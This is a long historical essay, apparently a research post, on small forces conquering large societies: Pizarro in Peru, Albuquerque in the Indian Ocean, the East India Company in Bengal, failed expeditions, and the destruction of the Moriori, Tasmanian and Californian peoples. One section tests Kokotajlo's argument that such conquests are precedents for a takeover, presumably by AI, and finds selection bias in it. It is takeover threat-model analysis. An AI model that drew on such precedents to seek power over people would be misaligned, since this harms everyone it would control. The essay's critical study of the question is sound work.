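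Meanwhile, the other Spaniards placed their guns on a platform in the town square and prepared to hide horsemen in the buildings around it. One of them recalled that some men wet themselves for fear of an attack. Atahualpa arrived late in the afternoon, carried on a litter, with attendants who sang and swept the road. A few had slings, but his veteran soldiers were still in camp or waiting their turn to cross a narrow causeway. A friar spoke to him about Christianity and showed him a religious book, which he rejected. Pizarro then gave the signal, and his men cut down the litter-bearers and seized Atahualpa.

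Estimates of the dead usually range from 2,000 to 3,000, or 12 to 18 for each Spaniard. The Andean chronicler Felipe Guaman Poma, quoted in PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, wrote that many people died in the crush and that the weight of the crowd broke down the walls of the square. The Spaniards had horses and steel swords, and their victims had walked unarmed into an enclosed space. The high ratio is therefore weak evidence of how 168 men would have done against an army in the open.

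### Why the army stayed still

That army was only a few miles away. It probably had at least 40,000 soldiers, more than 200 for every Spaniard. But an attack might have led Pizarro to kill Atahualpa, and Atahualpa ordered his men to keep away. He expected to buy his freedom and offered to fill one large room with gold and two with silver. His officers also had little reason to abandon him. They had just won a civil war for him, and they had no agreed successor if he died.

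Atahualpa still had to worry about his rival Huascar, whom Pizarro was eager to meet. The Spaniards let Atahualpa hold court and act as ruler while they collected treasure, and he probably used his remaining power to order Huascar's death. Atahualpa's men killed Huascar on the road to Cajamarca.

Atahualpa's authority protected the Spaniards even far from Cajamarca. In February 1533 three of them set out for Cusco, roughly a thousand kilometres away, through country that his generals controlled. In March Pizarro's brother Hernando reached Hatun Xauxa, where Chalcuchima, one of the best of those generals, had his army. The Spaniards thought there were 100,000 people in the square. Chalcuchima at first resisted going to Cajamarca, but a son of Huayna Capac persuaded him, and on 20 March he left with the Spaniards. Pizarro gained a second valuable prisoner without a fight. In April his partner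 Diego de Almagro arrived with about 150 more men, nearly doubling the force.

Central command made all this possible because a single order could restrain several armies at once. But Atahualpa's orders also served his own interests, and nobody tested whether his generals would have obeyed an order to disband for good. Pizarro also could not inherit his authority. In July 1533 the Spaniards executed Atahualpa on a charge of plotting an attack. Covey finds little evidence of a plot and thinks the Spaniards wanted to crown a prince whom the Inca nobility would accept. Soon afterwards, armed groups in the central highlands set out to avenge Atahualpa. They killed a son of Huayna Capac who was scouting for Pizarro, and called him a traitor. Two of Atahualpa's generals, Quizquiz in Cusco and Rumiñahui in Quito, fought on.

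The Spanish had long taken nobles prisoner for ransom. Covey points out that Spanish forces had captured King Francis I of France in 1525, and that Pope Clement VII had surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in 1527. Both made concessions, went free and kept their thrones. In Mexico, the Spaniards had seized Moctezuma but ended up fleeing his capital. Capturing a ruler could bring a large ransom and some months of safety, but Pizarro could go further in Peru because the side Atahualpa had defeated was looking for help against his generals.

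### Allies against Quito

On the march to Cusco, Pizarro presented himself as the enemy of the army from Quito. The evidence for local support in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) comes mostly from Spanish chroniclers. One wrote that people at Hatun Xauxa welcomed the Spaniards as liberators and pointed out Quito soldiers hiding in the town so that the Spaniards could kill them.

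Such alliances could easily fail. The lord of Tarama sent two envoys to offer 300 warriors, but Hernando de Soto, who led the advance party, suspected the envoys of spying, tortured them and sent them home mutilated. Near Cusco, however, a lord named Chilche arrived with three Cañari and promised to serve the Christians until he died. About 50 Cañari and Chachapoya joined the Spaniards as they entered the city in November 1533. The Cañari and Chachapoya gave more help in their own territories. Cañari leaders guided Spanish troops towards Quito, and the captain Alonso de Alvarado, who first entered Chachapoya territory with 13 men, later campaigned alongside 3,000 local warriors.

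Historians disagree more about the Huanca, who lived around Hatun Xauxa. In the 1970s Waldemar Espinoza Soriano argued that they had made a pact with Pizarro to free themselves from the Incas and had stayed loyal until 1554. He relied on statements from the 1550s and 1560s in which Huanca lords listed the help they had given the Spaniards. José Carlos de la Puente objects that these lords were asking the Crown for rewards. Perales Munguía adds that the celebrations Espinoza took as a welcome for Hernando Pizarro were probably part of the regular Inca festivals at Hatun Xauxa.

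Both objections weaken the idea of a pact made in 1533, but the Huanca lords could still have given much of the help they listed. They kept their accounts on khipus, knotted cords that Andean officials used to record people and goods, and those records are harder to dismiss than a story of unbroken loyalty. Perales Munguía also warns against treating any of these peoples as a single bloc. Some lords may have sent gifts simply because that was the Andean way of approaching anyone with power.

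The Spaniards' most important ally was an Inca, Manco, another son of Huayna Capac. Pizarro chose him after the first puppet ruler died within months. According to Pizarro's secretary, Manco promised to help drive out the Quito forces, whom he hated as foreigners. His support gave the Spaniards troops and let them claim to be restoring the Cusco dynasty. For about two years they governed largely through him.

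### The revolt of 1536

The Spaniards treated Manco more and more as a prisoner. They demanded gold from him, and Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco's brothers, took his wife. They had crowned Manco because people would obey him, and in the spring of 1536 he left Cusco and used that authority to call up an army against them. According to HistoryNet, neither the Spaniards nor their spies had known a revolt was coming.

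The siege of Cusco began in early May. The city held 196 Spaniards, about 500 Cañari and Chachapoya, and some African and Morisco slaves. Spanish writers put Manco's army at 100,000 to 200,000. The attackers burned much of Cusco, but the defenders held the main square and then captured the fortress above it. Many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant, so he could not keep the whole army together for long.

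The Incas had learned to fight horsemen by digging traps, flooding fields, and choosing ground that riders could not reach. Francisco Pizarro sent help across the mountains from Lima, his new capital on the coast. Weapons and Warfare describes how Manco ordered his general Quizo Yupanqui to retake the central highlands, where some 60 Spaniards under Diego Pizarro were already operating. Quizo's men trapped this force and several relief columns in narrow valleys and rolled rocks down on them. They killed well over 100 Spaniards, and perhaps nearly 200, which would be more than had captured Atahualpa.

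Quizo then attacked Lima, where the land was flat and Spanish cavalry killed him and many of his officers. The attack collapsed. The Spaniards had help there too. A noblewoman from Huaylas, whose daughter had two children with Francisco Pizarro, is said to have sent warriors. Archaeologists also found more injuries from Andean weapons than from Spanish ones on skeletons from a cemetery outside Lima that may date from this fighting.

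Manco's call also reached the north. A Chachapoya lord named Guamán, whom Atahualpa had once held prisoner, captured Manco's envoy and had him and his companions killed. This account comes from the son of another Chachapoya lord, who was petitioning for a reward. He said that his people alone had not dared to rise against "the bearded ones", but the case of the Cañari in Cusco contradicts that claim. Because the Chachapoya stayed out of the revolt, Alvarado could leave their territory and take his men south to relieve the besieged cities.

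Pizarro also wrote to Spanish governors across the Americas, and ships brought hundreds of men. Manco could destroy an expedition but had no navy to prevent the next one from landing. The siege of Cusco ended in March 1537, around the time Almagro returned from Chile with several hundred more Spaniards.

### Spaniards against Spaniards

Almagro promptly seized Cusco for himself. The Pizarros defeated and executed him in 1538, and in 1541 his supporters murdered Francisco Pizarro. Almagro's son lost a battle to the royal governor at Chupas in 1542. Gonzalo Pizarro then rebelled against the Crown and controlled most of Peru until 1548. Another Spanish rebellion lasted until 1554.

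The Spaniards were few and fought among themselves, but they kept control of Peru. Each side recruited Andean allies, and none of these allies meant to restore an independent Inca state. Chachapoya and Huanca troops served in the royal army at the time of the battle of Chupas. Manco's half-brother Paullu worked with the Spaniards and became their new puppet ruler in Cusco. Manco had withdrawn to Vilcabamba, a forested region north-west of Cusco, and set up a small state there. He took in several fugitives from Almagro's party, who murdered him in the mid-1540s.

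Nearly forty years after Cajamarca, the Spaniards were still using old hostilities to police the former Inca capital, and the Crown rewarded the groups that stayed useful. According to a description of Cusco from about 1571, the Cañari and Chachapoya there were great enemies of the Incas and paid no tribute. In return for the exemption, they guarded the magistrate at night, carried official messages and fought whenever the city went to war.

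### Dating the conquest

Vilcabamba lasted until 1572. Its ruler Titu Cusi, a son of Manco, spent years negotiating over its surrender and wrote an account of the conquest. Gillen (2013) re-examines that account in *Rethinking Titu Cusi Yupanqui’s Negotiations with Spanish Peru for Vilcabamba’s Surrender*. After Titu Cusi's death, the viceroy sent about 250 Spaniards and a larger Indigenous force that included Cañari. They captured his successor, Tupac Amaru, and a Cañari executioner beheaded him in Cusco.

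The length of the conquest depends on what counts as its end:

| Event | Date | Time since Cajamarca |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards occupy Cusco | November 1533 | 1 year |
| Siege of Cusco ends | March 1537 | just over 4 years |
| Last major Spanish rebellion ends | late 1554 | 22 years |
| Execution of Tupac Amaru | September 1572 | nearly 40 years |

The last date, 1572, makes the Spaniards look weaker than they were. Vilcabamba was remote and had few people, and once the viceroy decided to take it, the campaign lasted only months. The first date is more misleading, because the Spaniards could still have lost the whole highlands in 1536. If the conquest ended when the Incas could no longer drive the Spaniards out, 1537 is the best date, though establishing a government that both Andeans and Spaniards obeyed took much longer.

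By then the conquest had drawn in far more than 168 people. Lakeman estimates that the Spanish force eventually exceeded 1,000, not counting allies, though there were rarely more than 500 in one place. *The Men of Cajamarca* (University of Texas Press, 1972), the historian James Lockhart's study of the original group, shows that the gold and silver had made them rich enough to live splendidly in Spain, and many soon went home. People who had not been at Cajamarca did much of the fighting needed to keep Peru.

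## The Indian Ocean and Bengal: small fleets and hired armies

Small European forces also won territory in Asia, where no epidemic helped them as smallpox had in Mexico and where many of their opponents had guns. Between 1507 and 1515 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, whom Kokotajlo also cites, took three of the richest ports on the Indian Ocean with about one or two thousand men each time. Two and a half centuries later the English East India Company, a trading firm, gained control of Bengal, which had perhaps 20 million people or more. It then conquered much of India with a mostly Indian army.

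### Albuquerque's ports

Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498, by sailing around Africa. King Manuel wanted the spice trade, which Muslim merchants dominated, but Portugal had little more than a million people, too few to conquer the large states inland. Albuquerque, governor of Portuguese India from 1509, planned to hold a few places that merchant ships could hardly avoid: Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Aden near the entrance to the Red Sea, and Malacca on the strait between India and China. Goa, on India's west coast, would be his base.

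| Target | Attackers | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | about 500 Portuguese | unknown | Tribute, then withdrawal in 1508 |
| Goa, February 1510 | 1,600 Portuguese, over 2,000 Indian allies | little resistance | Lost in May |
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese | 8,000–10,000 men, 200 cannon | Held until 1961 |
| Malacca, 1511 | 700–1,500 Portuguese, 300–800 allies | 20,000 men | Held until 1641 |
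| Aden, 1513 | over 1,000 Portuguese, several hundred Indians | unknown | Failed |
| Hormuz, 1515 | about 1,500 Portuguese, 700 Indians | little resistance | Held until 1622 |

The figures for the size of opposing armies are the least reliable. Chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese had held the Indian port of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (Roger Lee de Jesus, 2021) puts the attackers at 5,000 at most. Cochin's small army also fought beside the 130 or so Portuguese, and the surrounding rivers and swamps let only a few attackers through at a time.

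Albuquerque had local help too. Timoji, a privateer serving the Hindu empire of Vijayanagara, encouraged him to attack Goa, which belonged to Vijayanagara's enemy, the Sultanate of Bijapur. Timoji brought 2,000 men to the first attack. In Malacca, a Hindu merchant named Nina Chatu smuggled out letters in which Portuguese prisoners described the sultan's forces. Chinese merchants supplied the figure of 20,000 men, and Kampar, one of the sultan's vassals, gave the Portuguese a base nearby.

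The sultan of Malacca had about 8,000 gunpowder weapons, but most were small, and one of the prisoners reported that the city was short of powder and trained gunners. The sultan relied heavily on hired foreigners. His city had no stone walls, and because it imported its rice, a hostile fleet could cut off its food. The Portuguese guns also had limits. On the way to Malacca, their shot bounced off the hull of a large Javanese junk, and the Portuguese needed two days to make it surrender.

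After storming Goa in November 1510, Albuquerque's men spent several days killing the city's Muslims. He reported to the king that about 6,000 had died and that he had ordered his men to spare the Hindu farmers and priests. A force of fewer than 2,000 could kill so many people because it had trapped them in a captured city. It spared the people whose taxes, food and cooperation it needed to stay there.

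Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook chapter, attributes these successes partly to the Portuguese targeting small, weak states. They obtained Macao from the much stronger Chinese through bribery and negotiation. Goa fits this explanation less well because it belonged to Bijapur, a sizeable power, though Bijapur's sultan probably died in 1510 and left a boy on the throne.

Albuquerque's failures had several causes. In 1507 he made Hormuz pay tribute and began building a fort, but some of his captains deserted with their ships, and he had to leave. He abandoned Goa in May 1510 when Bijapur sent a large army to recover it. At Aden the ladders broke under the weight of his men as they tried to climb the walls, and the attack failed. De Jesus also blames a breakdown of command and a lack of effective support from the ships. Without Aden, the Portuguese could never reliably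 close the Red Sea to rival spice traders.

### The limits of naval power

Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns and withstand the recoil, and most Asian states had no comparable navy. But this advantage faded quickly inland. When Bijapur's troops occupied a fort outside Goa in 1512, Albuquerque's ships bombarded it without much effect, and the defenders fired back with cannon. Albuquerque retook the fort with pikemen and gunners he had drilled in the latest European formations.

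Portugal's opponents also learned fast. A Chinese fleet beat the Portuguese in 1522, and the Chinese copied the guns they had captured. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin. A year later Governor João de Castro landed near Broach with about 1,800 men to face the sultan of Gujarat, who had around 5,000, with artillery and elephants. The Gujaratis fell back to draw him away from the river. Castro realised this and returned to his boats, where they would not follow him. De Jesus concludes that by then there was almost no technological gap on land.

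Control of the sea still made the ports hard to retake. Gujarati armies besieged the Portuguese fortress at Diu in 1538 and 1546, and both times the defenders held out because ships could bring them men and supplies.

### Gunpowder or partnership

The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives gunpowder much of the credit for European conquests. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), he argues that it "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". The Chinese invented gunpowder, but Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that Europeans developed it further because war in western Europe worked like a winner-take-all tournament.

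In a simple model of such a contest, two rulers compete for a prize, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military spending. If they are equally strong, each does best to spend a quarter of what the prize is worth. A more valuable prize leads to more spending, and rulers who fight constantly learn how to improve their weapons. An empire with no serious rival has less reason to spend. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, comparing the two historical theories, also describes Hoffman's argument that private adventurers in Europe faced few legal or financial obstacles to launching conquests.

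The political scientist J. C. Sharman disagrees. His *Empires of the Weak* (2019) calls European expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". Europeans sent small, often private expeditions overseas instead of the large armies they used at home. According to the Asian Review of Books' summary of his case, they held at best some coastal ports outside the Americas until well into the eighteenth century, often because the local ruler allowed it. Sharman's earlier article *Myths of military revolution* credits local allies for European expansion before the Industrial Revolution, but credits deference to powerful states even more. The East India Company's early history supports him. In 1690, after losing a short war with the Mughal Empire, it paid a fine and asked for the emperor's pardon.

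Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca by force, which "deference" describes poorly. De Jesus accepts Sharman's view that the Portuguese succeeded by holding coastal strongholds in a politically divided region. But he disputes Sharman's claim that Europeans fought almost entirely differently abroad, citing the drilled infantry of 1512. Hoffman's explanation works best at sea, where ships with heavy guns let a few men choose where to fight and leave if they were losing. It explains less on land, where opponents soon had similar weapons.

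Bengal is the harder test for Sharman's argument, because a European company took over a large territory there before industrialisation could have given it much advantage. StrategyPage complains that he doesn't adequately explain British success in India. But Sharman warns against treating Cortés, the Portuguese and the British victory at Plassey in 1757 as one long story of Western dominance, and the details of Plassey largely support him.

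### The bargain behind Plassey

By the 1750s Bengal was a Mughal province in name, but its governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently. The Company had traded there for more than a century. In June 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta after the British strengthened their fortifications without his permission. Robert Clive came by sea from Madras with a small army and retook the town in January 1757.

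Siraj had meanwhile made enemies at his own court, including Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who helped finance the government. They wanted to replace him as nawab, and the Company had troops. Historians disagree about whether the courtiers drew the British into their plot or the British did more to create it. In a secret treaty, Mir Jafar promised to pay the Company 10 million rupees once he was nawab, and several million more to people who had lost property in Calcutta. The merchant Omichund, who had carried messages between the two sides, threatened to reveal the plan unless he got a share. Clive showed him a fake copy of the treaty that promised him a share.

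The armies met near the village of Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, including 750 British soldiers and 2,100 sepoys, Indian infantrymen trained and paid by the Company. Siraj had about 50,000, or 16 times as many. But Mir Jafar and two other commanders in the plot kept their troops out of the fighting, so perhaps only 12,000 fought for Siraj, about four times Clive's force.

Rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder, but the British had covered theirs. Mir Madan, the nawab's loyal artillery commander, died under British cannon fire, and Siraj lost heart and fled. Fewer than 30 of Clive's soldiers died. Mir Jafar's son soon had Siraj killed, and Clive installed Mir Jafar as nawab.

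The agreement with Mir Jafar mattered more than the battle itself, since Clive's 3,100 men could hardly have beaten 50,000 if all of them had fought. But Clive could not be sure that Mir Jafar would keep his word. Mir Jafar waited to see how the fighting went, much as many of Cortés's allies had during the siege of Tenochtitlan, so the Company needed enough guns and disciplined troops to survive until he decided.

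### How taxes paid for an army

Mir Jafar could not pay everything he had promised, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. The new nawab began building a modern army and tried to free himself from British control. After losing a war with the Company in 1763, he joined forces with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and Shuja ud-Daula, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The allies brought 150,000 warriors to Patna in May 1764, where they faced 19,000 Company sepoys, according to Travels Through Time's *The Relentless Rise of the East India Company*, notes to an interview with the historian William Dalrymple.

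The decisive battle, at Buxar that October, was smaller. About 7,000 Company troops, fewer than 1,000 of them British, defeated an army usually estimated at 40,000. The three allied rulers were on bad terms, but most of Shuja's army did fight, and the Company had more than 800 killed and wounded. Buxar is therefore better evidence than Plassey for Hoffman's view that European methods of war mattered, although most of the men using those methods were Indian.

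In 1765 the defeated emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring Bihar. The Company paid him 2.6 million rupees a year for this right and at first left the collection to Indian officials. It spent much of the revenue on hiring more sepoys, who conquered more territory for it to tax. It attracted recruits by paying them on time, which many Indian rulers could not afford to do, and Indian bankers lent it money between tax payments. By the 1790s the Company's revenue exceeded that of any other power in India. It defeated the southern state of Mysore in 1799 and broke the Maratha states, its last major rivals in central and western India, by 1818.

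### What indirect rule cost

The Company left many Indian rulers on their thrones. Under a typical treaty, a ruler gave up an independent foreign policy, accepted a British representative at court, and paid for Company troops stationed in the territory. The ruler's own officials went on collecting taxes and judging disputes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, such rulers governed about two fifths of the subcontinent.

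Hired armies saved the British a great deal of manpower, and Indians paid for them. Awadh's payments for troops reached 7.6 million rupees a year in 1798, and in 1801 the Company took about half of Awadh's land instead of the money. Ordinary people in Bengal suffered more. The Company had taken over Bengal's revenue, and when drought caused a famine in 1769 and 1770, it kept demanding taxes and provided little relief. Estimates of the dead range from about one million to ten million.

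Just before the revolt of 1857, fewer than 1,000 senior British civil servants administered British India. About 45,000 British and 232,000 Indian troops supported them, roughly five Indian soldiers for each British one. Many more Indians worked as clerks, policemen and tax collectors.

### The revolt of 1857

The Company had separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The Bengal army was the largest and recruited heavily among high-caste villagers from Awadh. In 1856 the Company annexed what remained of Awadh, which angered many soldiers' families. The soldiers also had grievances about pay and overseas service, and they heard that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would offend both Hindus and Muslims.

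In May 1857 troops at Meerut killed their officers, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their leader. Within weeks the British had lost control of much of northern India. Most of the Bengal army's Indian regiments mutinied or had to hand over their weapons because the British no longer trusted them. The soldiers who had made British rule possible were already trained and armed, and they knew how their former officers fought.

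They had no common command, however, and the Madras army and nearly all of the Bombay army stayed loyal. Several Indian princes and Nepal helped the British. British officers recruited thousands of new soldiers in Punjab, where many people disliked the Bengal troops who had helped the Company conquer the region less than ten years earlier. Most of the soldiers who retook Delhi in September were Indian or Nepalese. Britain also sent tens of thousands of troops by sea, and the rebels had no navy to stop them.

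The fighting continued into 1859. By then the British government had taken over the Company's territories and begun to reorganise the army. It raised the British share of the troops from about one in six to about one in three and took most of the artillery away from Indian soldiers.

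## Cases that do not fit: failed expeditions and exterminations by small groups

In the cases so far, small forces conquered large societies, but destroying a people took many participants. Both patterns have exceptions. Many small expeditions conquered nothing, and some small peoples came close to extinction without the involvement of any large organisation. The greatest loss of life in the colonial Americas also happened without a plan to kill most of those who died.

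### Expeditions that failed

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, left Spain in 1527 with about 600 people to conquer Florida. Some deserted in the Caribbean, and a hurricane destroyed two ships. He landed in the spring of 1528, sent his remaining ships along the coast and marched inland with some 300 men. He had heard of gold in Apalachee, in the north, but found a farming people with no treasure. He held one of their chiefs hostage, much as Cortés had held Moctezuma, and the Apalachee attacked the next day. They then shot at his men from woods and swamps where horses were of little use. The Spaniards ate their horses, built five boats and tried to reach Mexico by sea. Only four of those who had marched inland got there, in 1536.

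Hernando de Soto, who had led Pizarro's advance party in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, nearly four times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He crossed much of what is now the south-eastern United States, seizing chiefs and making them supply food and porters. Each chief's authority ended at the border of his territory, so de Soto soon had to capture another. In 1540 a captive chief named Tascalusa led him into an ambush in the fortified town of Mabila. By Spanish accounts, de Soto's men killed about 2,500 people there, but they lost around 20 of their own and much of their equipment. The people of Casqui later joined him against their neighbours and helped him take one more town. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico the following year.

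Both men had enough soldiers and weapons, but neither found an empire to take over, with a ruler whom millions obeyed, full storehouses, and subject cities that would supply an army against their overlord.

Spaniards in Asia did find a kingdom with a disputed throne. In 1596 the authorities in Manila sent about 120 soldiers to Cambodia, where two adventurers, Blas Ruiz and Diogo Veloso, wanted to restore a king whom a usurper had driven out. A few dozen men stormed the palace and killed the usurper, but the expedition's commander then withdrew. Ruiz and Veloso still managed to put the old king's son on the throne, and he gave each of them a province. Manila had few troops to spare, and storms ruined an attempt to send reinforcements. In 1599 Malay and Cham fighters killed nearly all the Spaniards and Portuguese in Phnom Penh.

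William Walker, an American adventurer, got further in Nicaragua. One side in a civil war invited him, and he arrived in 1855 with fewer than 60 men. Within months he had captured the city of Granada and was governing through a Nicaraguan president. In 1856 he made himself president and legalised slavery. By then his main local allies had abandoned him, and the neighbouring states had united against him. He had also confiscated the property of the company whose steamers brought his recruits from the United States. Its owner, Cornelius Vanderbilt, helped Costa Rican troops capture the steamers. Walker surrendered to an American naval officer in May 1857, and a Honduran firing squad shot him three years later.

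### Counting the failures

These expeditions bear on an argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, and writes that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He points out that no other American empire was as large as the Aztec and Inca empires, and that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to attack.

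This is not true of conquistadors in general. Narváez and de Soto failed, and Francisco de Montejo failed twice to conquer the Maya of Yucatán before his son took the north of the peninsula in the 1540s. The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed one Spanish governor in 1553 and another in 1598, then drove the settlers out of most of Mapuche territory. Albuquerque's Indian Ocean campaign also included a major failure, at Aden in 1513, though Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan by that year.

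The claim holds up better if it is limited to the great centralised empires in the Americas, both of which fell to small Spanish forces with local allies. But these are only two cases, and they were not independent, because Pizarro could learn from Cortés. They are also better evidence about empires with resentful subjects than about small forces in general.

Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but he predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that similar stories must exist, and then found him. This is some evidence for his argument, since he could have found nothing. However, anyone looking for astonishing conquests will pass over failures such as Narváez, who came from the same country and period as Cortés and died having achieved almost nothing.

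A fair sample would have to include attempts regardless of how they ended. The Spanish Crown's licences would be a good start, because it issued them before the expeditions set out. Pizarro, Narváez and de Soto all had one. Cortés did not, so the researcher would also need letters and court records. The researcher would then have to decide in advance how small a force must be, whether a leader's repeated attempts count separately, and how long a conquest must last. Walker and the Spaniards in Cambodia would count as successes if the minimum were one year, but not if it were five. The researcher would also need to record whether the target had a central government, a civil war or discontented subjects, because these conditions may help explain why de Soto's larger army achieved so much less than Pizarro's.

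One clear success is enough to support Kokotajlo's more modest conclusion that such conquests are "occasionally possible", so selection bias does not refute it. But because of that bias, his three cases cannot be used to estimate how often a small force will succeed.

### The Moriori

The opposite exception would be a small group that destroyed a whole people. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, are perhaps the best-known victims. They numbered about 1,700 in 1835, and for centuries they had followed a law against killing, named after their ancestor Nunuku.

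That November and December, a British ship brought about 900 men, women and children from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from Wellington in two voyages. The crowded passage left them so weak that Moriori had to nurse them back to health, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The newcomers then began to claim the land and killed people who resisted. About 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders attacked after the Moriori had gone home. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, Moriori later took pride in not having killed any Māori.

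The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), an agreement with the Moriori, says the invaders killed around 300 of them, a sixth of the population, in 1835 and 1836. The invaders enslaved the survivors, worked them brutally, and forbade them to marry or have children. In 1862 Moriori elders sent the governor a list of the dead. NZ Herald reports that it named 226 people who were killed and 1,366 who died of "despair". Some of the second group had probably caught European diseases, which also killed many Māori. By the elders' count, about 14 per cent of the dead were killed directly. Only 101 Moriori were still alive in 1862, though an official had counted 160 a year earlier.

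The invaders had come for land, and at first they kept most of the Moriori alive as labourers. But they banned the Moriori from marrying or having children, which was enough to end a people within a lifetime. Preventing births within a group is one of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention.

No state planned any of this, but Britain let it continue. Solomon (2019), in *Moriori*, writes that the Crown "stood by and did nothing to help". James Busby, the British representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales in 1836 that the expedition would probably lead to the "extermination or enslavement" of the Moriori, but they did not act. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but sent no official until 1855. That official became the local magistrate and repeatedly asked for a policeman, but never got one. In 1858 he held meetings at which Māori promised to free the Moriori,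 and conditions improved somewhat even though he had almost no means of enforcing the promise. A modest government presence 15 years earlier might therefore have saved many lives.

Slavery officially ended in 1863. In 1870, a court awarded more than 97 per cent of the main island to Māori claimants, most of whom had already left. The Moriori survived as a people, and their trust now has about 2,000 registered members.

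### Tasmania

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British founded a colony there in 1803. Their bands were small and fought with spears and clubs. As sheep farms spread over their hunting grounds in the 1820s, a guerrilla war began that killed more than 200 colonists and, by recent estimates, some 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Stockmen and soldiers often crept up on camps at night and fired on people as they slept. A handful of armed men could kill much of a band this way.

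The government also supported them. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828, which let soldiers shoot Aboriginal people in the settled districts. In 1830 he offered £5 for each adult captured and £2 for each child. That October he sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the country in a long line, hoping to drive the remaining bands onto a peninsula. After about six weeks, the force had captured two people and killed two.

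The line had failed, but George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom the government employed as a negotiator, travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to come in. The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. Only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847. Others survived elsewhere, especially on the islands where sealers had taken Aboriginal women, and thousands of Tasmanians today descend from them.

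### California

California had about 150,000 Indigenous people in 1846, when the United States began taking it from Mexico, and about 30,000 by 1870. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley used newspapers, letters and official records to count between 9,492 and 16,094 violent deaths from 1846 to 1873. Sherburne Cook had earlier counted about 4,300, and Gary Clayton Anderson, who rejects the term genocide, accepts no more than 2,000. Newspapers could exaggerate a massacre, but many killings in remote places were probably never recorded. Even Madley's highest figure equals only about 13 per cent of the population decline. Disease, hunger, forced labour and a falling birth rate explain most of the rest.

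Small parties of vigilantes and militiamen did much of the killing, often by surrounding a village at dawn. The state paid many of them. Madley counts 24 state militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,340 people, and finds that the legislature raised up to $1.51 million for such campaigns. The federal government later reimbursed much of the cost, and its army also carried out massacres. An 1850 law allowed settlers to take Indigenous people as forced workers and made it nearly impossible to convict a white person on an Indigenous person's testimony. Between 10,000 and 27,000 people became forced labourers, several thousand of them children.

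### What made these peoples easier to destroy

| | Population before | Killed directly | Population later | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori | about 1,700 (1835) | 226–300 | 101 (1862) | Ignored warnings, tolerated slavery |
| Tasmania | several thousand (1803) | 600–900 in the war | 47 in the government settlement (1847) | Martial law, bounties, removal |
| California | 150,000 (1846) | 9,492–16,094 (Madley) | 30,000 (1870) | Paid militias, allowed forced labour |

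Isolation helped prevent escape, as ghetto walls and guards did in Poland. The Moriori, unlike Denmark's Jews, had no neutral country within reach, and no foreign warship came for them as one did for the Armenians on Musa Dagh. In Tasmania and California, the victims lived in small, scattered communities, so attackers could target one at a time without registers or trains. Guns let them do so at little risk but did not help much with finding people, as Arthur's line showed.

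These groups of attackers look small mainly because their victims were few. The Chatham Islands had one invader for every two Moriori. In Rwanda, by Straus's count, there was about one attacker for every four Tutsi. Tasmania had more than 20,000 colonists by 1830, when probably only a few hundred Aboriginal people remained, and California's newcomers outnumbered its Indigenous people many times over by 1860. A few hundred people can destroy a people of one or two thousand, but these cases give no reason to think that so few could destroy a people of millions.

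### The population collapse in the Americas

Millions of people died after the conquests of Mexico and Peru. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. The middle half of their results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million. For 1600 they used six million, the median of several earlier estimates, which implies a fall of 54.5 million people, or 90 per cent.

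The range of 87 to 92 per cent for the loss is too narrow. It appears to reflect only uncertainty about the population in 1492, with the later population held fixed at six million. Published population estimates for 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and 14.4 million in 1600 would mean a loss of 76 per cent. The 54.5 million figure is the fall in population, which differs somewhat from the number of deaths because it also depends on how many children the survivors had.

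PRI (2019) calls this collapse the largest mortality event in history relative to world population, and second only to the Second World War in absolute numbers. The comparison is uneven because the war lasted six years and the collapse took more than a century. Over 108 years, the loss averages about 1,400 people a day. That is roughly the daily death toll in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, but spread across two continents.

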